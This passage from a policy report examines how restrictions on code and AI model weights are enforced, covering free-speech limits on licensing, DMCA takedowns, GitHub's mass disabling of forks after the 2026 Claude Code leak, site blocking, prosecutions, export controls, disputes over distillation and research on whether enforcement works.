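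Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems sensible, because the protections would cost the government little compared with having a court strike down the whole scheme. The Supreme Court's licensing cases suggest what they would have to be. In 2002 it upheld Chicago's permit system for large events in parks, which ignored what people wanted to say there. It held that such a system needs clear standards and effective review by a court, but not all the conditions it had set for film censors. A licensing law for weights could meet both sets of conditions if it

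- published the dangerous abilities that would justify refusing a licence,
- ignored a model's opinions,
- gave officials a short deadline and made them explain any refusal, and
- made the government go to court quickly to defend a refusal, and prove its case there.

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 did almost none of this. It set no published standard for granting a licence, and Congress has exempted the department's export decisions from ordinary court review, although judges can still hear constitutional claims. The government's later framework for releasing models is voluntary, which makes it harder to challenge as a licensing scheme. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the government had not published the framework. But if officials began to treat it as compulsory, a developer could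 argue that they were applying secret standards.

### Outside the United States

Most other countries leave governments more room than the United States does to restrict files. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to share information, including across borders, but allows restrictions that are set out in law, have a legitimate aim and are proportionate. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that running The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, was a form of expression, but found the convictions of two of its founders justified because they had helped people infringe copyright. A European publisher of weights might therefore find it easier than an American one to show that free speech law applied, but harder to win. In Britain, judges can declare that an Act of Parliament violates the convention, but they can't strike it down, so a ban on possessing certain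 image generators would stay in force until Parliament changed it. China's constitution also includes a right to free speech, but Chinese courts don't use it to overturn laws. Paradis notes that Chinese rules require AI systems to follow "socialist core values".

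## How is a restriction enforced once copies are online?

A company usually enforces a restriction by complaining to the website that hosts the file, which then removes it. No judge is involved, so most people whose files are removed never get to make a free-speech argument. Going to court is slower and more expensive, but it can work against people who ignore complaints.

| Method | Who can start it | How fast it works | Whom it binds |
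|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown notice | A copyright owner | Hours to days | Nobody, though most large hosts comply |
| Injunction | Anyone with a legal claim against the defendant | Days for a temporary order, often years for a final one | The defendant, and people who knowingly help the defendant disobey |
| Site blocking | A rights holder, through a court or agency | Usually weeks or months | Internet providers in one country |
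| Domain seizure | Prosecutors with a warrant | Soon after a judge signs | The company that runs the domain registry |
| Prosecution | Prosecutors | Usually years | The defendant |
| Revoking, gating or deleting | The company that controls the product or website | At once | That company's users |

### Notice and takedown

A copyright owner can send a takedown notice without hiring a lawyer or registering the copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes what happens next:

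1. The host promptly removes the material.
2. The host tells the user who posted it.
3. If the user thinks the removal was a mistake, they can send a counter-notice, which the host passes on to the owner.
4. The host waits at least 10 and at most 14 business days.
5. The host puts the material back, unless the owner has sued the user in the meantime.

A user who did nothing wrong therefore loses the file for at least two weeks. The user also takes a bigger risk than the sender of the notice. Under section 512, as published by GovInfo, the sender swears under penalty of perjury only to having authority to act for the copyright owner. The user must swear to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, give a name, address and telephone number, and accept that a federal court can hear a case against them. Someone who posts code anonymously may prefer to lose the file rather than reveal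 their identity.

Someone who sends a takedown notice can owe damages to the user and the host if they knowingly misrepresent that a file infringes copyright. In *Lenz v. Universal* (2015), a music company had demanded the removal of a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. The Ninth Circuit held that the company had to consider fair use before sending the notice, but that it wouldn't be liable if it sincerely believed the video wasn't fair use, even if that belief was wrong.

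Few GitHub users contest DMCA takedown notices. TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year* reports that GitHub processed more than 2,000 notices in 2024, and that only 41 were contested by users or withdrawn by senders, which kept 103 projects online. The other notices weren't necessarily correct, since many users may have decided that a counter-notice wasn't worth the risk.

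The Copyright Office stresses that hosts never have to comply with a notice, but doing so protects them from damages for their users' infringement. That protection became less valuable in March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. GitHub welcomed the ruling in its *Developer policy update* as confirmation that a service is not automatically liable for what its users do, without evidence that it meant to encourage infringement or materially contributed to it. Hosts now risk less by rejecting a doubtful notice, although complying is still the easiest way to avoid a dispute.

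### When a project has thousands of copies

GitHub calls a user's copy of someone else's project a "fork". Until 2014, disabling a project automatically disabled every fork, including those their owners had changed substantially. GitHub announced in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) that copyright owners would have to investigate and list each fork.

GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* now has an exception that lets GitHub disable a whole network of more than 100 repositories if the sender of a notice states that they have reviewed a representative number of forks and believe that all or most infringe as much as the original. If a notice concerns only some of the files in a repository, the owner gets about one business day to remove them, but GitHub gives no such warning before disabling a repository when the notice concerns all of it.

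Under the exception, one notice can take down many repositories. In 2025 GitHub processed 2,661 notices, which affected 47,228 repositories, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. August and November accounted for almost half of those repositories, probably because of a few complaints against projects with many forks.

### Complaints about circumvention tools

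Section 512 doesn't cover circumvention tools. Someone accused of posting one therefore has no counter-notice procedure, and the host has no safe harbor from a trafficking claim, so each host has to make its own rules.

GitHub's rules for takedown notices about circumventing digital locks are unusually favourable to developers, and it tightened them after the dispute over youtube-dl. The sender has to explain what the lock is, how it controls access to a copyrighted work, and how the project is designed to get around it. Engineers and lawyers then review the claim. If they can't tell whether it is valid, GitHub leaves the project up. If they find it valid, GitHub tries to contact the project's owner before disabling anything, and offers a referral for free legal advice.

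This review is expensive, and there are more claims to review each year. GitHub received 63 in 2020 and 645 in 2025. GitHub's *Exploring an increase in circumvention claims in our transparency data* (2024) explains that part of the increase was an abrupt jump caused by a new question on its complaint form, which asks senders directly about circumvention. The figures therefore exaggerate how much the underlying disputes have grown.

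Google gave websites much less protection when it removed links from its search results. In 2021 someone posing as the US Copyright Office got it to delist web pages by alleging circumvention, according to Techdirt's *Fake 'U.S. Copyright Office' Imposter Gets Google To Delist URLs* (2021). TorrentFreak, whose own news article was the target of a similar complaint that year, reported that Google had no official appeal process for these removals. Websites could send a counter-notice if they were wrongly accused of piracy, but could only ask Google to reconsider if they were wrongly accused of supplying a circumvention tool.

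### The Claude Code leak

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI coding tool. A routine update included a file of about 60 megabytes that let anyone recover the original code, some 512,000 lines. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, quickly noticed, and within hours people had copied the code across GitHub, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release.

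*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the leak exposed the "harness", the software around the model that tells it how to use other tools and limits what it does. Competitors could study the harness to improve their own products, but they could not run Claude on their own computers because the leak did not include any model weights.

Anthropic told GitHub that an entire repository containing the leaked code infringed its copyright, and that most of the forks did too. Because the network of forks had more than 100 repositories, GitHub disabled all of it, about 8,100 repositories (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Many were forks of one of Anthropic's own public repositories, which contained none of the leaked code. The copy named in the complaint was apparently part of the same network. One developer lost a fork that held only examples, documents and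 short instruction files for the tool.

Anthropic soon withdrew most of the complaint, narrowing it to one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which reproduces a PCMag report. Those made up just over 1% of what GitHub had disabled. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, wrote that the removal of legitimate forks "was not intentional" and that the company was working with GitHub to fix it.

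Jenkins (2026), *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* give the number of disabled repositories as the number of notices. The difference matters because a single statement about a "representative" sample was enough to disable thousands of projects whose owners had done nothing wrong. Someone preparing 8,100 separate notices would have had many more chances to notice the mistake.

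Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, overstated the law when he said it was illegal to send a takedown notice for something that breaks no copyright. The affected developers would also have had to prove that Anthropic knew its claim was false, and Cherny's explanation points to a mistake. They were fortunate that Anthropic reversed the removals quickly, because restoring their projects through counter-notices to GitHub would have taken at least ten business days.

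### Who wrote the code?

Anthropic's ownership of the leaked code is also open to doubt. Jenkins cites reports that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code, so the human-authorship rule raises the same doubt about copyright here as it does for model weights. Evren notes in *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote* that no court had yet applied this rule to the output of an AI coding tool. In Evren's view, an engineer who chooses the program's structure, rejects some of the AI's drafts and reorganises others has a better claim to authorship than one who accepts whatever the AI produces. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of Claude Code was produced in each way.

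The takedown procedure let Anthropic avoid this question, because a notice doesn't have to include proof of ownership and the sender doesn't have to register the work first. To sue, Anthropic would normally have to apply for registration and tell the Copyright Office which substantial parts an AI had generated.

The doubt probably doesn't help people who copied all 512,000 lines, since they would also have copied whatever Anthropic's engineers had written themselves. It is more useful to people who rewrote the code. Within a day of the leak, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the program's core in another language, Python. GitHub users bookmarked Jin's project, Claw-Code, more than 100,000 times.

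Rewriting a program in another programming language doesn't by itself avoid infringement, just as translating a novel into French doesn't. But copyright doesn't protect what a program does, so anyone may write new code that does the same things. To do this safely, companies often use a "clean room", in which one team studies the original and describes its functions, and another team that has never seen the original writes the new program from that description. Jin had studied the leaked code, so Claw-Code was not a clean-room project in that sense. A court would first have to work out which parts of the original a human had written, then compare the two programs and decide whether Claw-Code had taken protected expression or only methods.

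Anthropic doesn't appear to have asked for that comparison. It removed direct copies, but Claw-Code was still online when Jenkins wrote at the end of April.

### Orders against distributors, hosts and linkers

A judge can issue a temporary order within days. The film studios got one against Eric Corley less than a week after suing him over DeCSS. The order bound Corley, the other defendants, and anyone who knowingly helped them disobey it, but not a stranger who posted DeCSS independently. A mistaken order can take far longer to correct. Andrew Bunner waited about four years for a California appeals court to rule that the order against him was unlawful.

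Judges can also issue orders against hosts, even those that section 512 protects from damages. They can order a host to cut off access to infringing material at a particular location, close a user's account, or do something else if it is the least burdensome way to achieve the same result. The judge must first hear from the host and consider the burden on it, the harm to the copyright owner, whether the order would work, and whether it would interfere with lawful material elsewhere. Because of these limits, a court order is less likely than a notice to remove thousands of unexamined forks.

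Section 512 also covers search engines and other services that link to infringing copies. These services keep their protection by removing the link when they receive a valid notice, so copyright owners seldom need a court order. No such procedure exists for an ordinary person who links to a circumvention tool, so the studios had to sue Corley to make him remove his links.

### Blocking a site or seizing its name

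If a website and its owner are abroad and the owner ignores complaints, a rights holder may be able to have internet providers block access to the site. British courts can order this even if the providers have done nothing wrong. In *Nintendo v. Sky* (2019), the High Court ordered the main British internet providers to block four websites that advertised or sold devices for getting around the locks on Nintendo's Switch. The usual British law on site blocking covers copyright infringement, so the judge instead used the court's general power to grant injunctions. The order did not remove the files or devices, and it had no effect outside Britain.

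American law allows a judge to order an internet provider to block a specific foreign online location, but courts have rarely used this power. In January 2012, after Wikipedia and other websites went offline in protest, Congress dropped a bill that would have made such orders much easier to get. The *Cox* ruling may make them harder to get, because an American rights holder usually has to show that a provider is liable for infringement before a judge will restrain it.

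Fast blocking leads to more mistakes. Italy's Piracy Shield, built mainly to stop illegal football broadcasts, requires providers to block an address within 30 minutes of a report. In October 2024 it blocked part of Google Drive, cutting off Italians who were trying to open their own files. Neither Google nor those users could object beforehand.

In the United States, prosecutors can seize a website's domain name, the address people type to reach it. They persuade a judge, usually without telling the owner, that the name is probably being used for a crime. The company that runs the registry then redirects visitors to a government notice. The .com registry is American, so this works even if the website's owner and servers are abroad. In July 2025 the FBI seized nsw2u.com and several related addresses that offered pirated console games.

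An owner who is never charged with a crime can wait more than a year to get a seized domain name back. In November 2010, federal agents seized dajaz1.com, a hip-hop blog, over songs it had posted. The blog's owner said people in the music industry had sent him the songs for promotion. The government returned the name in December 2011 without charging anyone.

### Criminal cases

ElcomSoft, a Russian firm, was the first company tried under the DMCA's criminal provisions. It sold a program that removed restrictions from Adobe's electronic books. The program was legal in Russia, but Americans could buy it online. In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a programmer who had worked on it, after he gave a talk at a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. Sklyarov spent about three weeks in jail and could not return home until December, when prosecutors agreed to drop the charges against him if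 he testified.

A jury in California acquitted ElcomSoft in December 2002. Prosecutors had to prove that the company had acted wilfully, meaning it knew it was breaking the law. Jurors said afterwards that they thought the program was illegal but weren't convinced that ElcomSoft had meant to violate American law. In a civil case, that doubt might have reduced the damages but would not have prevented an injunction. Sklyarov had still lost five months because of the prosecution.

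Gary Bowser, a Canadian, received the best-known prison sentence for trafficking in circumvention tools. He worked for Team Xecuter, a group that sold devices and software for running pirated games on the Nintendo Switch and other consoles. Police arrested him in the Dominican Republic in September 2020. He pleaded guilty in the United States to two charges, and in February 2022 a judge in Seattle sentenced him to 40 months in prison. He also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution and another $10 million to settle its civil suit.

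Bowser ran websites and dealt with customers, and said he had earned about $320,000 over seven years. The two men charged with him had still not appeared in court when he was sentenced. A prosecution can thus fall hardest on whichever member of a group the police can arrest. His case was also much easier for prosecutors than ElcomSoft's, because he admitted knowingly breaking the law and the group had sold tools for playing pirated games.

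The maximum penalties under export law are higher. Each wilful violation of the Commerce Department's rules carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The law on military exports, which once covered encryption programs and gun files, has the same maximums. The Commerce Department can impose civil fines of about $374,000 per violation, at the 2025 rate, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. It can also bar the offender from exporting.

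Courts have imprisoned people for sharing controlled information. In 2009 John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, received a four-year sentence for offences that included giving Chinese and Iranian students access to data from a military drone project. But no court appears to have convicted anyone under export law for openly publishing a program or a model's weights. A prosecutor who tried would have to overcome the exclusion for published material and probably a free-speech defence, neither of which helped Roth.

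### Controls that companies apply themselves

A company that controls a product can sometimes enforce its rules without finding the person who broke them. AACS LA revoked the keys of film players that had leaked them. In 2025, Nintendo blocked Switch 2 consoles that had been used with Mig Switch cards, which can hold copied games, from its online services. Some people who bought a used console found that Nintendo had already blocked it. They had no court order to appeal, so they had to persuade Nintendo to unblock the console or get a refund from the seller.

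A developer of open weights can control only who downloads the official copy. Hugging Face lets developers "gate" a model, so that users must log in, share their contact details and accept the licence before downloading it. The developer can also approve each request by hand. Gating gives the developer a record of who agreed to the terms, which would be useful in a contract case, but it doesn't prevent an approved user from passing the file on. Someone leaked Meta's LLaMA about a week after Meta began accepting applications from researchers.

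Blocking by country works better for hosted models than for open weights, because the provider can refuse each connection. OpenAI began blocking API access from China and other unsupported countries in July 2024. A developer of open weights mostly relies on its licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4 doesn't give people and companies based in the European Union the right to use the models themselves, but nothing in the weights file checks where the model is running.

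These blocks also affect people who aren't suspected of wrongdoing. In 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions, and some developers lost access to their private projects. GitHub restored full service to Iran in January 2021, after the US government gave it a licence.

Model hosts can also remove files that no law prohibits. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board. Because its rules bind anyone who uses the site, Hugging Face did not have to decide who owned the weights or whether they were speech.

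Hosts must also satisfy the companies they rely on. In May 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image generators, banned models made to depict real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies. The ban covered harmless models as well as those used to make fake nude pictures. Despite the ban, Civitai's card processor stopped serving it that month.

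## How do people evade and resist restrictions, and what does enforcement achieve?

Some people who object to a restriction, or find it inconvenient, break it secretly, for instance by opening accounts under false names. Others break it openly because they want the public or a judge to notice. Still others stay within the law by moving the work to another country or choosing a different product. Better detection helps only against people who are hiding, because protesters usually announce what they are doing and a company that lawfully changes supplier has broken no rule.

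### DeCSS as a poem, a shirt and a prime number

In early 2000, after Judge Kaplan first ordered Eric Corley to stop posting the DVD decryption program DeCSS, David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, put up a web page of "CSS descramblers". The page presented the decryption method in many forms, from working source code to explanations in English. LinuxSecurity's *Gallery of CSS Descramblers* quotes him asking "where exactly should the line be drawn?" if a judge could ban the program but not a description of the same algorithm.

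Other people sent him new versions. Schoen (2004) recalled anonymously contributing a poem of 456 haiku stanzas that explains how to decrypt a DVD. A company called Copyleft became a defendant in a DeCSS lawsuit for selling T-shirts printed with the source code, according to Slashdot's *If You Can Put It On A T-Shirt, It's Speech*.

The oddest version was a prime number. A computer file is a string of bytes, and anyone can read a string of bytes as one very long number. In 2001 Phil Carmody, a programmer interested in primes, compressed the source code of a DVD decryption program, called the resulting number k, and looked for a prime of the form

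k × 256² + n

Multiplying by 256² adds two empty bytes to the end of the file, and n fills them. The software that unpacks the file ignores extra bytes at the end, so n could be any number up to 65,535 without damaging the code. About one in 3,200 numbers of this length is prime, so Carmody could expect around twenty primes among his candidates. He found one at n = 2,083. He also found a longer prime from the same file, and Charles Hannum, another programmer, wrote a version whose uncompressed text was a prime.

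PrimePages' *illegal prime* asks whether a number becomes illegal if it contains illegal code. Every digital file is a number, including every pirated film, so the answer depends on section 1201's three tests for a forbidden tool. A mathematician who listed Carmody's number among other large primes would have a decent defence, but someone who posted it with instructions for unpacking the program it contains would not.

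USENIX's *Other DeCSS Issues*, a slide from a 2002 talk, lists Touretzky's gallery and the T-shirts among the things that would violate the DMCA under the reasoning in Corley's case. Yet when Wired profiled Touretzky, the film industry had sent him only threatening letters, according to Linux Today's *A Thorn in Hollywood's Side*. Suing a professor over a poem would probably have given the industry's opponents the test case they wanted.

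Corley lost his case despite the protest. The Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech but still upheld the order against him. The gallery did show that it is hard to distinguish a program from a description of it, and in practice the film industry made that distinction by choosing whom to sue.

### Writing encryption outside the United States

People could lawfully avoid the American export rules of the 1990s by writing encryption programs outside the United States. Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two programmers in Australia, did this from a published specification alone, whereas the volunteers who scanned the PGP books still depended on American code.

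In 1995 Eric Young and Tim Hudson began SSLeay, a free software library for SSL, Netscape's protocol for secure web connections. Because they wrote it in Australia, they could include full-strength encryption and distribute it to most countries without US government approval. Americans could download it too, although a US patent on RSA encryption limited how they could use it.

US export rules made it harder for Americans to help improve foreign encryption software. A foreign program came under the rules once it was in the United States, so an American who fixed a bug might need a licence to send the corrected version back. From the end of 1996, the rules also restricted Americans from helping foreigners develop encryption products. OpenBSD, an operating system project based in Canada, relied on programmers outside the United States for its encryption code.

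American companies followed the work abroad. In 1999 RSA Data Security, which controlled the RSA patent, opened an Australian subsidiary and hired Young and Hudson. Other programmers continued SSLeay under the name OpenSSL, which became one of the most widely used encryption libraries.

The export rules therefore failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners who looked for it, and they moved some expertise out of the United States. They had more effect on people who used whatever encryption came with their browser. They also affected foreign software, because OpenSSL had to support weak export-grade methods to communicate with American programs. OpenSSL was one of the programs vulnerable to the FREAK attack, which researchers announced in 2015.

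### Licence terms that disappear along the way

Many people who break a licence may never have read it, and are neither protesting nor hiding. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from 364,917 datasets to 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, and from popular models to applications on GitHub. They found the applications by searching for the names of 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes", then kept the 136,375 GitHub projects whose code ran a model instead of just mentioning it.

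In 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application (35.5%), the application's licence conflicted with the model's, usually because it lacked one of the model's conditions. Most of these models had licences written specifically for AI, which often forbid certain uses. Only 0.4% of the links from such models led to an application that also had an AI-specific licence.

These figures show that the conditions are rarely passed on, but not that a third of the links break the law. Many of the applications probably contain only the model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs them. Their developers may not be distributing the model, in which case the conditions on distribution might not apply. The rate also depends heavily on how a researcher defines a conflict. It was 3.2% under the European Union's compatibility table, which wasn't designed for AI licences.

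The companies that publish models are careless too. Common open-source licences let people do almost anything with a file as long as they keep the licence text and copyright notice, which is hard when the publisher left them out. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 models and datasets that 15 major organisations had released under such licences. Only seven included both the licence text and a copyright notice, and none of the 116 from Google or the 133 from Meta did.

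Jewitt and colleagues calculated that developers could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts between models and applications by changing the application's licence. That suggests better tools and clearer labels would achieve more than lawsuits, at least with developers who don't particularly want to ignore the terms.

### Copying a model's abilities without its weights

A company can copy some of a hosted model's abilities through distillation without obtaining its weights. In the original 2015 version, a new model learns to match the probabilities that an existing model assigns to each possible answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that developers now usually use only the answers, which they generally collect through an API.

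The company's main problem is the provider, whose terms forbid using the answers to build a competitor and who can close the company's accounts, so the company has a reason to hide. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models since at least late 2024. According to MeriTalk, the agencies put the total at billions of tokens from millions of interactions. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports the agencies' claim that the companies sent requests by several routes to get unauthorised access and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

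*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its AI model, Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily have that many, so a provider would have to notice that the accounts were connected to detect such use.

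China's Foreign Ministry called the September accusations unfounded. The Commerce Ministry said that distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also used, and threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies for it. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, said that the agencies had provided no evidence, but acknowledged that the agencies accepted distillation as a legitimate technique. The Commerce Ministry's defence of distillation doesn't address the main American complaint, which was about unauthorised access and broken terms.

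Researchers had already criticised the lack of evidence for July's accusation against Moonshot, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. On the separate question of how much the companies gained, *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that answers from a leading model are an efficient way to get a new model started on reasoning, but are far from the main reason for Chinese companies' progress.

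The copied material may be a small share of a model's training data. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2, and three companies split those exchanges. But a small number of well-chosen examples late in training can change a model considerably, so this calculation doesn't show how much the copied answers affected the model. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without them and comparing the results.

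Closing fraudulent accounts may also achieve less than it once did. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that developers can now use strong open-weight models as teachers, so they don't need access to Claude or GPT. If the open model's licence allows this, they aren't breaking any rule. Stout argues that the provider of a hosted model is best placed to stop large-scale copying, because it can see payments, accounts and request patterns long before a regulator can.

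### Switching to another supplier

After the Commerce Department's letter of June 12, 2026 made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers could lawfully switch to another developer's model. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes how quickly competitors took advantage. Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as free from the risk of export controls.

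Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was a coincidence. The marketing was certainly a response to the letter, but Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 overnight. At most, the letter affected when the company released the model and how it described it.

They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of usage in late 2024 to roughly 61% among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' prompts to many models. Most of that rise can't be a reaction to the letter. Chen and Li report that Chinese models had led American ones on OpenRouter for 19 consecutive weeks by September 6, so the lead began in late April, more than six weeks before the letter.

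OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch between models. Its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and they count tokens, so a cheap model can lead without earning the most money. The letter may well have made foreign customers trust American suppliers less, but nobody seems to have published the comparison needed to measure that, which is between foreign and American customers' spending before and after June 12.

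### What happened when Britain blocked pirate sites

It is hard to tell from a single case what would have happened without enforcement. Researchers have better evidence about films and music, where they can track sales or users before and after a measure takes effect. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied three rounds of court-ordered blocking in Britain. In each round, the largest internet providers stopped their customers from reaching certain sites, but the sites stayed online.

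| Sites blocked | Visits to the blocked sites | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Fell by 80–95% | Rose at other BitTorrent sites | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Fell by 80–90% | Fell at file-storage sites, but not at BitTorrent sites | Rose by 8% |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Fell by 88% | Fell | Rose by 7–12% |

The percentages for paid streaming are for people who had used the blocked sites. For 2014, the researchers had data on 24,620 people who had agreed to let a company track their browsing. Almost everyone in Britain was subject to the blocks, so with no unaffected group for comparison, the researchers compared people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never done so. The frequent visitors' behavior changed the most, as would be expected if the blocks caused the change.

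Users could get around a single block by switching to another site they knew, or by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. When many sites disappeared at once, users had to find a new one, learn how to use it and decide whether to trust it, and some apparently thought a subscription was less trouble.

The effect on streaming was real but small. The 7–12% increase amounted to one extra session every four to six months for each affected user. The study also followed people for only three months after each round, so it can't show whether they later returned to piracy. Smith's 2016 report on the same blocks, *Website Blocking Revisited*, put the fall in total piracy among affected users at 22%. The 2020 article makes no claim about the size of the fall at unblocked pirate sites, because heavy users were already visiting them less before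 the blocks began.

The researchers belong to or work with a Carnegie Mellon centre that receives money from the film industry. Danaher said in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* that the centre guaranteed his right to publish whatever he found. The researchers' results for The Pirate Bay also match a Dutch study, which found no lasting fall in piracy when providers in the Netherlands blocked the site.

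Removing the files themselves seems to have a larger effect. Danaher and colleagues cite a study that found digital film revenue rose by 6.5–8.5% after American authorities shut down Megaupload, a large file-storage site, in 2012. When German authorities closed Kino.to, which mostly linked to files stored elsewhere, new sites replaced it. Deterrence can also wear off. After Sweden made it easier to identify people who shared files, music sales rose by 36% for six months, then returned to normal as enforcement weakened.

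### How often takedown notices are wrong

A count of removed files doesn't show whether they should have been removed. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) and a group of law students checked by hand a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests, drawn from more than 108 million that a public archive had received over six months. Nearly all of the requests had gone to Google's web search.

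In 4.2% of the requests, the sender targeted material that clearly wasn't the work in question. The margin of error was about 2.3 percentage points, so between 2 and 7 million requests in the whole set probably had this flaw. Another 28.4% were questionable for other reasons. Some didn't properly identify the work or the file, and about one in fourteen targeted what might have been fair use.

A court might have upheld many of the requests counted in the 28.4%, so that figure is not an error rate. Automated systems appeared to have sent all the requests in this sample. The researchers also examined requests to Google's image search, which came mostly from individuals and small businesses, and had serious doubts about 70.2% of them. One person had sent more than half of the image search requests, and without hers the figure was 36.8%.

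A post on a University of Akron blog made the weak objection that 1,826 requests were too few to represent 108 million. The precision of a random sample depends mainly on its own size, not the size of the population. Its complaint that the study covered only one search engine is fairer. The study's funders included Google, which receives these notices and had an interest in the result, though Urban and colleagues say no funder directed their work.

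The researchers also interviewed hosting companies and copyright owners, and found that most of the hosts still received few enough notices for people to review them. GitHub resembles these hosts more than it resembles Google's search engine, so its error rate could be quite different from Google's. But human review did not prevent the mistaken removals after the Claude Code leak.

### How far the evidence carries over to code

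The findings about films and music are most useful for programs with many casual users. A typical emulator user, like a typical film pirate, will probably give up if the program becomes hard to find or starts carrying viruses. Nintendo can sell more games without removing every copy if it makes copying more trouble than buying for enough people.

They are much less useful for keeping a file from a few determined people. An 88% fall in visits to a website could be a great success for a film studio, but it would be a failure for a government trying to keep a dangerous model from a terrorist group, because the group needs only one copy and can share it privately.

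People who stop pirating films can subscribe to a streaming service instead, and the British study measured that switch. But many people who want a restricted program have no lawful substitute. Linux users who wanted DeCSS, for example, were more likely to look for another copy than to give up.

The closest evidence on export rules concerns physical goods. Stout describes a study of American controls from 2007 on sales to China. The controls reduced imports of the targeted products in the short term, but the affected Chinese companies and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. A delay can still be valuable if the government uses the time well. Controls on model weights are less able to cause a delay, because someone who obtains the file doesn't have to build a substitute.

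### What enforcement achieved in the main cases

The best-known cases about code had no comparison group, so the gains in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Case | What the restriction targeted | Did copies stay available? | Delay or deterrence | Others affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 1991–2000 | Sending programs such as PGP abroad | Yes | Kept strong encryption out of much American software sold abroad | Foreign shoppers and, later, American web users |
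| DeCSS, from 1999 | Posting the program or linking to it | Yes, on hundreds of sites | Stopped Corley and closed some sites | Linux users and others with lawful reasons to decrypt DVDs |
| AACS key, 2007 | Publishing the key | Yes, far more than before | Almost none | Owners of players that needed an update |
| Liberator gun files, 2013–2018 | Posting designs online | Yes, on other sites | Kept Defense Distributed from posting them for five years | Other designers, who risked needing a licence |
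| LLaMA weights, 2023 | Sharing the leaked weights | Yes | Little | GitHub users who had copied only a download script |
| Yuzu, 2024 | Supplying the emulator | Yes, in copies and successors | Ended the original project and its income | People who played games they had bought |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Sharing the leaked source code | Yes, at least as a rewritten version | Removed many direct copies | Owners of thousands of unrelated GitHub projects |
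| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Foreigners' use of two hosted models | No | Cut off access for up to 19 days | American customers |

Only the restriction on hosted models made the product unavailable, because Anthropic controlled the only copies. In the other cases, enforcement worked mainly against identifiable people with something to lose, such as Corley and the developers of Yuzu.

Stopping the developers matters more when a program needs continued work. Emulator developers have to keep adapting the program to new games and devices, so losing an experienced team can hold it back even if thousands of copies remain. Model weights and keys don't need this upkeep. People stopped using LLaMA, for example, mostly because better models came out.

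### Does suppression always spread the material?

People often claim that trying to suppress something online makes it more popular. They call this the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued a photographer in 2003 over an aerial picture of her house. Before the lawsuit, people had downloaded the picture six times, and two of those downloads were by her lawyers. More than 420,000 people visited the website hosting it over the next month.

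The revolt on Digg over the AACS key is the clearest example among the cases in the table. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied a much larger event, China's sudden blocking of Instagram in September 2014. Many users got VPNs to keep using Instagram, and these also let them reach other websites that China had blocked for years.

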